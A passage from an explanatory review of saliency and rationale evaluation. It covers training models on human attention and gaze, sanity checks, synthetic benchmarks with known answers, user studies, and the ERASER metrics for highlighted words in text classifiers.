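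Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding, the extent to which a model bases its answers on the relevant parts of the image. Their measure, Correctly Predicted but Improperly Grounded (CPIG), is the percentage of correctly answered questions for which the region with the highest sensitivity is not among the three most relevant regions according to people. CPIG was 70.24% for HINT with human maps and 80.22% for SCR with relevant regions, lower than for the other versions. By this measure, about 30% and 20% of their correct answers were properly grounded, compared with about 8% if the region were chosen at random from 36. The measure is strict, since a model that relied mostly on the fourth most relevant region would fail, and it assumes that sensitivity accurately reflects what the model used.

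In the table, training with HINT on human maps raised the rank correlation from 0.011 to only 0.102, and training on random regions produced nearly half of that increase. Agreement with people can therefore rise a little even when training contains no information about where people looked.

The harmonizer's result does not depend on HINT's. ImageNet's common categories are the same in training and testing, so forgetting them would not raise accuracy. HINT lowered accuracy on VQA v2, where the common answers also stay the same. But regularisation can also help a classifier on ordinary test photographs by reducing overfitting, so the harmonizer needs the same test.

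### Models trained on gaze

More recent systems apply the penalty to attention weights instead of gradients, and use gaze as the target. Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, trained VLMs on first-person video from people wearing cameras and eye trackers. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing, or predict the next two seconds from the previous five. Pani and Yang inserted an attention block between each model's image encoder and its language decoder. For every frame, they combined the wearer's gaze over the last 200 milliseconds into a heatmap, leaving out points that the camera's movement had made unreliable, and added up the heatmap within each image patch. The penalty is the KL divergence between the attention weights and the gaze:

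$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_t\,\|\,H_t)$$

Here $A_t$ holds the attention weights for frame $t$ and $H_t$ holds the patch scores for gaze. With the arguments in this order, the divergence is large when the model attends to places where the wearer did not look.

Pani and Yang measured agreement by counting how many of the ten patches with the highest attention weights fell within the area of human gaze. This overlap rose from 42% to 68%. The predictions also improved. When predicting what would happen next, OpenFlamingo, one of the five models, went from 0.653 to 0.751 on a scale where 1 means that the model's sentence has the same meaning as the reference. The language model GPT-4V wrote the reference sentences.

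Several controls test whether the gain comes from the altered network rather than from gaze. OpenFlamingo scored 0.632 with the attention block but $\lambda$ set to zero, and 0.670 with extra attention layers and no gaze. A target made from a single gaze point per frame gave 0.651, no better than the original model. So some versions of the penalty do not help, unlike in the HINT experiments. However, none of these controls uses gaze from a different clip. The single points differ from the combined heatmaps mainly in being narrower and noisier, so they test the shape of the target, not whether it has to fall in the right place.

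*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) trains a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Because robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, a separate network predicts where a person would look. The training penalty is KL(gaze ‖ attention), the KL divergence of the predicted gaze from the model's attention, which is large when the model ignores a place that the predicted gaze covers.

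The overlap, measured as the share of all predicted gaze that falls on the model's ten most attended patches out of 256, rose from 19% to 51%. *Gaze-VLM* uses a different measure, so the two pairs of figures do not show that the VLM matches people better than the robot model does. The 19% and 51% figures are also based on gaze predicted by a network, although the predictions overlapped well with the recorded gaze of volunteers who watched the same kind of video.

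On ten simulated tasks that involved picking up an object from a described location, Pani and Yang compared several targets for the penalty:

| Target for the attention weights | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a network adjusted with the volunteers' recordings | 94.8% |
| Gaze predicted from single still images (DeepGaze) | 86.3% |
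| Equal weight on every patch | 57.1% |

The DeepGaze row is the most useful because its target has the general form of human gaze but does not depend on what is happening in the video. It brought almost no gain, which suggests that the benefit depends on gaze that fits the task rather than on simply adding a penalty. The equal-weight target is a weaker control because it trains the model to spread its attention over everything, which is likely to do harm whatever the penalty's other effects. Pani and Yang did not include a shuffled target, with gaze from another moment or another task, which would have kept the concentration of real gaze while removing its relevance.

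Two of the ten tasks also account for about 8 of the 9.6 points gained. In one of them, picking up a bowl next to a plate, the model completed 50% of attempts without the penalty, 70.7% with the equal-weight target and 100% with predicted gaze. In that task at least, part of the improvement did not depend on where the target directed the model's attention.

The controls across the four methods compare as follows:

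| Method | Map the penalty acts on | Irrelevant or shuffled human maps tried? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT and SCR | gradients | yes, inverted and random | same accuracy as with human maps |
| Neural harmonizer | gradients | none described | unknown |
| *Gaze-VLM* | attention weights | no, only single gaze points and no gaze | gain disappeared |
| Robot model | attention weights | no, but equal weights and still-image gaze | gain disappeared |

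### Agreement after training

Training a model to match human attention maps changes what a comparison with those maps can establish. Agreement with people needs an explanation in an ordinary classifier, because nothing in its training rewarded it, but a harmonised network is trained to agree. The harmonised network's score of 72.6% shows that the training worked and carried over to new photographs, but it is not independent evidence that the network relies on the parts people marked or that its gradient map is faithful.

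Penalising a model for what its saliency map highlights can correct the map without changing what the model depends on. If researchers took the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow and penalised it for any gradient on the snow, it could start using the animal's face. It could also keep using the snow in a way that the gradient does not register, for example by making the score jump at a certain amount of snow and stay level on either side. In photographs with plenty of snow, the gradient on the snow would then be near zero and the map would highlight the face, even though removing the snow would still change the answer.

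Harmonising the transformer penalised its gradient maps for differing from human attention maps, but hardly changed how well its attention rollout agreed with people. A penalty on one kind of map therefore need not affect another. Rollout agreed with people better than gradients did before the training, and worse afterwards. Anyone choosing between the two methods by their agreement with people would have switched from rollout to gradients only because the loss had acted on the gradient maps.

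Tests that the training did not target are still useful, especially those that differ most from the penalty. Fel and colleagues found that harmonised networks also matched the Clicktionary maps more closely, but this is a modest check because those maps come from a similar game and the comparison uses the same gradients. Their experiment with partly hidden photographs is a stronger check because it scores the network's answers and uses no saliency map. The harmonised transformer needed to see only about as much of the animal as people did, unlike the ordinary one. The training evidently changed how the network recognises objects, at least when only the marked parts are visible. Hiding the marked parts and leaving the background would test the further claim that the network no longer depends on the surroundings.

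Comparisons between models need the same care. DenseNet121 got its ClickMe score without training on human maps, whereas researchers trained the harmonised transformer to match them. A ranking that places DenseNet121 below the transformer therefore mixes alignment that emerged from learning to classify with alignment that was a training objective.

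## What agreement with people shows about a saliency map

A network trained on human maps will agree with people whether or not its saliency map is faithful. Agreement looks more informative when the network has never seen a human map, and researchers have used it to judge saliency methods. They seldom write out the reasoning behind this, but it appears to be as follows:

1. People mark the regions that settle the task.
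2. An accurate model uses those regions.
3. A faithful saliency map shows what the model used.

If all three assumptions hold, a faithful map of an accurate model will match the human map, so a mismatch is evidence that the saliency map is unfaithful. To conclude that a matching map is faithful, we also have to assume that unfaithful maps rarely match.

### Objections and replies

Gaze maps are the weakest evidence of which regions determine the answer, because they include places people looked at that didn't help them. When people mark regions deliberately, they mark one that is enough for an answer even if others would also do. The best response is to check the human maps by showing the marked regions to other people, as was done for VQA-HAT and ClickMe. This check shows that a marked region is sufficient, but not that a model must use it.

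The claim that an accurate model uses the same regions as people is the most doubtful of the three. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) produced such a model on purpose by training classifiers on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In one version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and the third had no watermarks.

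The classifiers that could use the watermark were the most accurate on test pictures like those they had trained on. Their AUC, the probability that a random picture of one animal outscores a random picture of the other, was 0.92, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for the other two groups on pictures like their own training pictures. When the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the first group's AUC fell to 0.79. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model uses the animal to classify the picture. Measuring accuracy on pictures where the shortcut fails would help, but someone has to think of the shortcut first.

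The claim that a faithful map shows what the model used is ambiguous because "used" has more than one meaning. Clark and colleagues discuss a watermark that is equally common on images of the two animals a classifier must tell apart, and so carries no information about the label. Where the watermark covers part of a dog, the best possible classifier still has to account for it to separate the dog's fur from the pattern on top. A faithful map might therefore mark the watermark, although nobody asked to mark evidence of a dog would do so.

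One reply is to define "used" with a rule. Wang and colleagues list one called sensitivity, which gives a feature a nonzero score if changing it changes the prediction, and a score of zero if the model does not depend on it. Under this rule, the watermark should get a nonzero score. The rule makes the third claim clearer but weakens the first, because the people who made the human maps were answering a different question.

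### A classifier that recognises boats by the water

Suppose almost every boat in a classifier's training pictures is afloat, and the classifier has learned to label a picture "boat" whenever it detects water. Its accuracy is high because its test pictures come from the same source. People asked to mark the evidence for "boat" mark the hull and the sails. For simplicity, suppose also that a saliency map always marks either the boat or the water.

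| The classifier uses | The saliency map is | The map marks | Match with the human map | Verdict from the human map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boat | faithful | the boat | yes | good map (correct) |
| the boat | unfaithful | the water | no | bad map (correct) |
| the water | faithful | the water | no | bad map (wrong) |
| the water | unfaithful | the boat | yes | good map (wrong) |

Suppose people attend to the boat in a photo. A saliency map that matches the human map could be a faithful map of a classifier that uses the boat or an unfaithful map of one that uses the water. A mismatch is equally ambiguous. Comparing the two maps is a valid test of faithfulness only if the classifier uses the boat, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

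Someone could test whether the classifier relies on the boat or the water by painting the boat out of the picture, filling the gap with more water, and running the classifier again. If the score for "boat" stays high, the classifier relies on the water, and the map that marks the water is the faithful one.

The example also shows how much a match is worth when we are unsure what the classifier uses. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier uses the boat, and $u$ the probability that an unfaithful map marks the boat anyway. If these do not depend on each other, Bayes' rule gives

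$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}\cdot\frac{q}{u}$$

For a mismatch, the last fraction is $(1-q)/(1-u)$. The table starts from even odds that the map is faithful.

| $q$ | $u$ | Chance that the map is faithful after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
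| 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% | 71% |

In the first row, agreement with people is good evidence that the map is faithful, as is usually assumed. In the second row, unfaithful maps mark the boat as often as faithful ones do, so agreement isn't evidence either way. In the last row, agreement is evidence against the map, because a method that nearly always marks the boat would do so even for a classifier that uses the water.

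### Where the comparison earns its place

The first row is a realistic case. If a boat classifier also recognises boats in dry docks and gives empty lakes a low score, it can't be relying on water alone. $q$ is then high, and a map that marks only the water is probably wrong. Agreement with people is reasonable evidence for a saliency method when we have independent reason to think the model uses the object.

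A mismatch that recurs over hundreds of pictures is also a useful warning. If the saliency maps for a boat classifier repeatedly highlight water, either the classifier has learned a shortcut or the saliency method is faulty. The comparison can't show developers which is true, but it can show them where to run an intervention.

A saliency map also has to be readable, because even an accurate map fails as an explanation if nobody can understand it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out that a complete list of a classifier's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but useless to everyone. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) dropped three methods, including plain gradients, after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy for users. But agreement with human attention measures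 readability only indirectly, and the two user studies described below measure it better.

### Maps of a network with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) provide a way to find out how often a given method's unfaithful maps match human attention maps. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and computed the saliency maps again. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what the network learned.

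"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random values in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down to the first layers. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM and from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, did not change at any stage.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the pixel values, gave a mixed result. The shape of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warns that a person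 looking at such maps could easily mistake them for real explanations.

In a second test, networks were trained on small pictures of digits or clothes whose labels had been shuffled. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still gave most of the digit a positive score. Adebayo and colleagues compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stays the same after that, it cannot have been explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

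They trace the problem to edges. Consider a network with one 3 by 3 filter $w$ that adds up all the positive responses of the filter across an image. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Across a uniform patch of sky the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant and the map is flat. At the outline of a bird the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it, even if the weights are random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

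People mark objects, and in a typical photograph many of the sharpest edges belong to the object. A method that draws edges will therefore match human maps fairly well for any network, including one that has learned nothing. In the comparison by Langlois and colleagues, the maps from guided backpropagation agreed best with people. Some of that agreement may well have come from the pictures rather than from what the networks had learned, but Langlois and colleagues did not run the comparison with random weights.

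*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, reporting that its results depend on the images used. The researchers built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did. Guided backpropagation probably failed on ImageNet because a single object often dominates the photograph, so an edge map and a correct map look much alike.

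*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every saliency method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, but cautioned that results depend on how the weights are drawn.

Passing the weight-randomization test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A method that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a transformer designed to be interpretable, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the model.

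### Pictures with a known answer

Another approach is to build pictures in which the relevant region is known, so that $q$ is close to 1 by design. Arras and colleagues did this with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. Their version, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 scenes with three to ten objects each. It includes 39,761 simple questions about one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and 100,000 more complex ones. The program that draws a scene records which pixels belong to which object, so it can mark the tiny cyan sphere exactly. The background is the same in every scene, so it provides no clue to the answer.

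They trained a VQA network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, then computed maps with ten methods. Their main score is the share of a map's total relevance that falls on the object the question asks about, calculated as in the energy-based pointing game. LRP scored 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71, guided backpropagation 0.58, plain gradients 0.49 and Grad-CAM 0.09. A map that highlighted all the objects equally would score between a tenth and a third, so LRP must have distinguished the right object from the others.

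Arras and colleagues note that this is the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues found for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. They suspect that randomising a network takes it too far from the real prediction for the test to be fair. The result with two-object images suggests a simpler explanation. Guided backpropagation may do badly on photographs with one main object and reasonably well where it must distinguish between several. Grad-CAM's score rose to 0.29 for large objects, which suggests that it performs poorly partly because its map is too coarse for small ones.

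Two features of the study favour some methods over others. First, Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the benchmark. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.71 when its path started from an image in the average colour but only 0.27 when it started from a black image, the usual choice. Someone explaining a real classifier has no such score to guide the choice. Second, Samek, a co-author, is one of the inventors of LRP, the top-ranked method, so an independent replication would be welcome.

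They also checked their assumption that the network uses the object in question. Questions about colour can be answered only from the object itself, and their scores were much the same as those for other questions. But this check relies on the saliency maps being tested. The accuracy on a plain background is better evidence. They concede that the network might judge an object's shape from its shadow, which the marked pixels leave out.

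Newer benchmarks vary the difficulty of the scene or remove the network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with some shapes made very small to expose maps that are too coarse. It is still an assumption, though a reasonable one, that the shapes match what the network uses.

*ShapBPT* (2026) avoids that assumption by replacing the network with a formula. If $G$ is the set of pixels in the object and $S$ the set of pixels left visible, the "model" outputs

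$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}$$

A saliency method can be tested on a formula that outputs the fraction of an object's patches that are visible. If the object covers patches 1 to 3 and patches 1, 2 and 5 are visible, the output is 2/3. The correct map is then known, because every pixel of the object counts equally and the background doesn't count. The experiment with this formula used 574 ImageNet images. Class-activation maps can't be tested this way because the formula has no layers to read, and a method that explains the formula well may still fail on a real network.

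Clark and colleagues planted a watermark in pictures of dogs and cats and varied whether the classifier had any reason to use it. They tested each picture with and without the watermark, and each time divided the map's average score inside the watermark's area by its average score over the whole picture. If the maps show what a classifier has learned, this ratio should be high for classifiers that used the watermark to tell dogs from cats and much lower for the others. Classifiers that used the watermark should have a high ratio even on pictures without it, because a missing watermark suggested a cat.

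The first group did have a high ratio on pictures with the watermark, but so did the other classifiers, under all five methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP. The watermark's presence accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, and whether it had been linked to one of the animals in training accounted for at most 3%. On pictures without the watermark the ratio was around 1, even for the first group. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter, and when the researchers recoded the pictures so that bright pixels had small values, the watermark received much less importance.

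In a well-known 2019 result, researchers found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and they credited the method with exposing the classifier's shortcut. Clark and colleagues ran LRP with the same settings, and their result casts doubt on that conclusion because it suggests that the map would have marked the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it.

The evidence is less clear for the classifiers that never saw a watermark in training. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had the watermark, so it affected their answers, and a faithful map might mark it a little. But that doesn't explain why classifiers that depended on the watermark had much the same maps as classifiers that didn't.

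### Are the maps that look right the ones that pass?

| Method | Weights replaced at random (Adebayo and colleagues) | Share on the right object (Arras and colleagues) | Share on any object (Arras and colleagues) | Irrelevant watermark (Clark and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | 0.49 | 0.66 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | 0.09 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Guided backpropagation | map stays the same | 0.58 | 0.72 | not tested |
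| Integrated Gradients | signs change, shape remains | 0.71 | 0.97 | marked |
| LRP | not tested | 0.85 | 0.96 | marked |

No method in the table does well throughout. Guided backpropagation gives crisp outlines that agree with human attention maps, but its results are mixed. Plain gradient maps are speckled and hard to read, but they change when the model's weights change, as they should. LRP and Integrated Gradients put almost all their scores on objects in the CLEVR scenes, where only the objects are conspicuous. When Clark and colleagues added something conspicuous but irrelevant, both methods marked it.

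A saliency map's appearance is a poor guide to whether it reflects what the classifier used. Adebayo and colleagues describe the risk as confirmation bias, in which a viewer who sees the object outlined assumes that the classifier used it. A score for agreement with human attention maps quantifies the same impression, so it has the same weakness.

### Do people work better with maps that score well?

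Agreement with people might still be a good test of a saliency map if helping people matters more than faithfulness, and if the maps that agree with people help them most. Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this. Participants saw a picture with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's score. Others saw a heat map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier, or three similar pictures from the training data.

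The study had 320 participants, about half working on ImageNet pictures and half on pictures of dog breeds, with at least 30 for each kind of help. The classifier was right on a third of the pictures and wrong on another third, and the remaining third had been altered slightly to make it fail. The table gives the participants' average accuracy in percent.

| Help in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
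|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly, so maps of the classifier were not significantly more useful than a map with no information about it. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with no help. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures in their natural proportions. The classifier alone, with a cut-off on its confidence, reached 80.8%. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with the best heat map reached 88.8%. The heat map that contained no information about the classifier came within about two points of the best, so much of the benefit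 probably came from drawing attention to the object.

The altered pictures of dogs show that a plausible map can mislead people. Participants who saw a heat map tended to accept the wrong label more often than those who saw only the classifier's confidence. The maps usually marked some part of the dog's body, which looks reasonable whatever breed the classifier names.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked whether maps that overlap well with human-drawn boxes help people more. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, participants' accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with IoU, 0.21 with the pointing game and 0.15 with a test of box drawing. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, all correlations were between -0.12 and 0.07. This is good evidence that such scores are a weak guide to usefulness, but it probably understates the link. As few as two people judged each picture for each method, and the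 analysis covered only pictures that the classifier got right, on which the correct answer was always "yes". Scores that compare maps with human attention maps instead of boxes might also do better.

Colin and colleagues set a task that depends more directly on understanding the classifier. Participants studied pictures together with the classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps. They then predicted its answers to new pictures, this time without maps, so that a map could not simply reveal the answer. The utility of a method is participants' accuracy after training with its maps, divided by the accuracy of those who trained without maps:

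$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{prediction correct, trained with maps})}{P(\text{prediction correct, trained without maps})}$$

The study recruited 1,150 people. After the researchers excluded careless participants, each of the three tasks had 30 people per condition. The published figures combine three sessions. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier got wrong. One control group trained with maps that showed whatever stands out in a picture and were made without the classifier.

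| Maps in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignoring the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM maps, people predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% without maps. The maps could help only by directing people's attention away from the animal and towards the snow or grass. The most useful maps were therefore probably ones that would score poorly against human attention maps, since people asked to mark a husky would presumably mark the animal.

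The control maps did not help in this task, whereas in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the heat map that ignored the classifier did as well as Grad-CAM. The results probably differ because the studies asked people different questions. Looking at the object helps someone decide whether a label is right, but predicting a classifier's output requires information about the classifier.

None of the maps helped on ImageNet, and the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove the marked pixels, did not predict where maps would be useful. The complexity of a map and the difficulty of telling which feature inside the marked region matters were better predictors. A high faithfulness score therefore does not guarantee that a map is useful, and a study that claims usefulness has to measure it.

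### What to report alongside an agreement score

A careful protocol would still report how well a saliency map agrees with people, together with results that limit what the number can mean:

- **Agreement of maps that ignore the model.** These include a central blob, an edge filter and a program that finds eye-catching objects. If a method correlates at 0.45 with human maps and an edge filter at 0.42, the network has contributed very little to the score.
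- **Agreement of the same method on a network with random weights.** This estimates how often the method would match people if it had nothing to explain.
- **The model's accuracy when the usual context is missing or misleading**, such as boats on land and empty lakes. Without this, a mismatch could come from a faithful map of a shortcut.
- **The effect of hiding regions on the output.** The test should cover the regions that the map marks and, separately, those that people mark, using more than one kind of filling, because the filling can itself change the answer.
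- **A score on pictures with a known answer**, including some with a conspicuous but irrelevant object. The researchers should fix the method's settings beforehand.
- **Any use of human maps in training or in choosing settings.** If training used them, a control with irrelevant regions is needed as well, since such regions raised VQA accuracy as much as the right ones did.
- **A test with users, if the claim is that the maps help people.** It needs one group without maps and another with maps that ignore the model.

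The first two checks need no new human data and only a few more runs of the same code. Hiding regions takes more work, but it is the only check on the list that tests what this model does with these pictures. Where its result conflicts with the agreement score, it is the better evidence about faithfulness.

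## The same problem with highlighted words in text

Explanations of text classifiers raise the same difficulty as saliency maps. When a model labels a film review positive, an explanation method scores each word for how much it mattered. Researchers compare the highest-scoring words with a rationale, the words an annotator marked as the reason for the label. In text, though, the usual benchmark also includes a test that deletes words and reruns the model.

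*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven collections of text with human rationales, including film reviews, fact-checking claims and reports of medical trials.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose an annotator reads the review "The acting is superb and the ending is moving" and marks "acting is superb" and "ending is moving", while the explanation highlights only "superb". Precision is 1 because the annotator also marked that word, but recall is 1/6 because the annotator marked six words in total. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.29. DeYoung and colleagues also compute IoU for whole phrases and count a match when it exceeds 0.5. "Superb" has an IoU of 1/3 with "acting is superb", so it doesn't count as a match, just as a box around an elephant's head doesn't match a box around the whole elephant. The explanation could still be correct, because the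 classifier may have relied on only that word.

Many methods score every word instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues compute precision and recall at a series of score thresholds and report the area under the resulting curve (AUPRC).

### Deleting the words

The deletion test uses two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicted from text $x$, and $r$ the highlighted words:

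$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words go, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so, confusingly, a low value is good. Suppose the classifier gives the example review a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50:

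| Highlighted | Probability without these words | Probability with only these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "superb" and "moving" | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| the whole sentence | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

"Superb" alone is almost enough for the prediction, but deleting it changes the prediction little because "moving" supports the same label. Highlighting every word scores best on both measures but explains nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore limit the highlight to the average length of the human rationales in each collection. They also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

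They compared attention weights, gradients and LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. The table shows three of the seven collections, with comprehensiveness averaged over the five cut-offs.

| Word scores | Film reviews: AUPRC | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Commonsense questions: AUPRC | Commonsense questions: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: AUPRC | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness |
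|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews and commonsense questions, ranking the three methods by comprehensiveness reverses their ranking by agreement with people. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven collections but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On the sentence pairs, LIME did best on both measures. Comprehensiveness is a deletion test, which gives LIME an advantage because LIME computes its scores from how the model's output changes when the text is altered.

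### Necessary and sufficient evidence

The two measures are relevant to a question that Das and colleagues left open: in what "semantic space" would necessary and sufficient regions make sense? They had argued that any region containing a sufficient region is also sufficient, and that the smallest necessary region is hard to define in pixels.

The example review has nine words, so a researcher could test all 512 possible selections. But there may be more than one smallest sufficient selection. If "superb" and "moving" are each sufficient alone, an annotator who marks "superb" and an explanation that marks "moving" disagree completely, even though both selections are sufficient. Comprehensiveness is high only when little usable evidence remains outside the highlight, so it favours marking both words. Similarly, in the picture of the cat, a map of the face could be sufficient and still score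 badly on comprehensiveness if the model can also recognise the cat from its tail.

The rule about larger regions is also less reliable for a classifier than it seems. "Superb" may be enough for a positive label, but "far from superb" contains it and means the opposite.

Human rationales do not always pass these tests. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) scored the rationales of six collections using four kinds of model. Some rationales failed because annotators left out relevant text. For a claim about the year of an album's release, the rationale omitted the album's title and had a sufficiency of 0.005, on a reversed scale where 1 is best. In a comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one, and deleting it barely changed the model's output (comprehensiveness 0.001).

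Other failures came from the measures. A harmless comment contains no attack to mark, much as a street without a dog offers nothing to outline. Its empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model's default answer was "no attack". Carton and colleagues correct for such defaults by dividing by the difference that the whole text makes:

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x) - m(x\setminus r)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)}$$

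Here $\varnothing$ is the empty text. In the invented review, "superb" scores 0.05/0.45, or 11%, and the pair of words scores 96%. They rescale sufficiency in a similar way, and the empty rationales then score much lower.

RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was the most accurate of the four models. In five of the six collections, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler models such as logistic regression, but deleting those words generally affected the stronger models more. Sufficiency alone would suggest that accurate text models rely less on the words people mark, much as accurate image classifiers seem to have diverged from human attention, but comprehensiveness suggests the opposite. RoBERTa may use the marked words together with their context, though it may also handle sentence fragments poorly.

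### Judging plausibility and faithfulness separately

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using either human judgement or human-provided labels to test faithfulness. Explanations of wrong predictions matter as much as explanations of right ones, and any standard based on what the model should have done measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

They extend the rule to user studies with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

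DeYoung and colleagues accept the distinction and report agreement and faithfulness separately. There is a harder dispute over whether deletion measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion assumes each part of the input contributes independently, which they do not necessarily endorse. The assumption fails for the invented review, where "superb" matters much more once "moving" is deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no method will be faithful on every input, and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

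A model can even be trained to highlight the words annotators would choose while basing its prediction on others. Some systems have one part that selects words and another that sees only the selection and predicts the label. DeYoung and colleagues treat these highlights as faithful by construction, assuming that the two parts are independent. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how this can fail, using an invented review of a film about the history of Iran whose author was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selecting part has learned to imitate human rationales and to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It chooses a negative label because of "Iran", then sends "disappointed" to the predicting part. The highlight matches a human rationale and is enough for the second part to predict the label, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would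 make the prediction positive.

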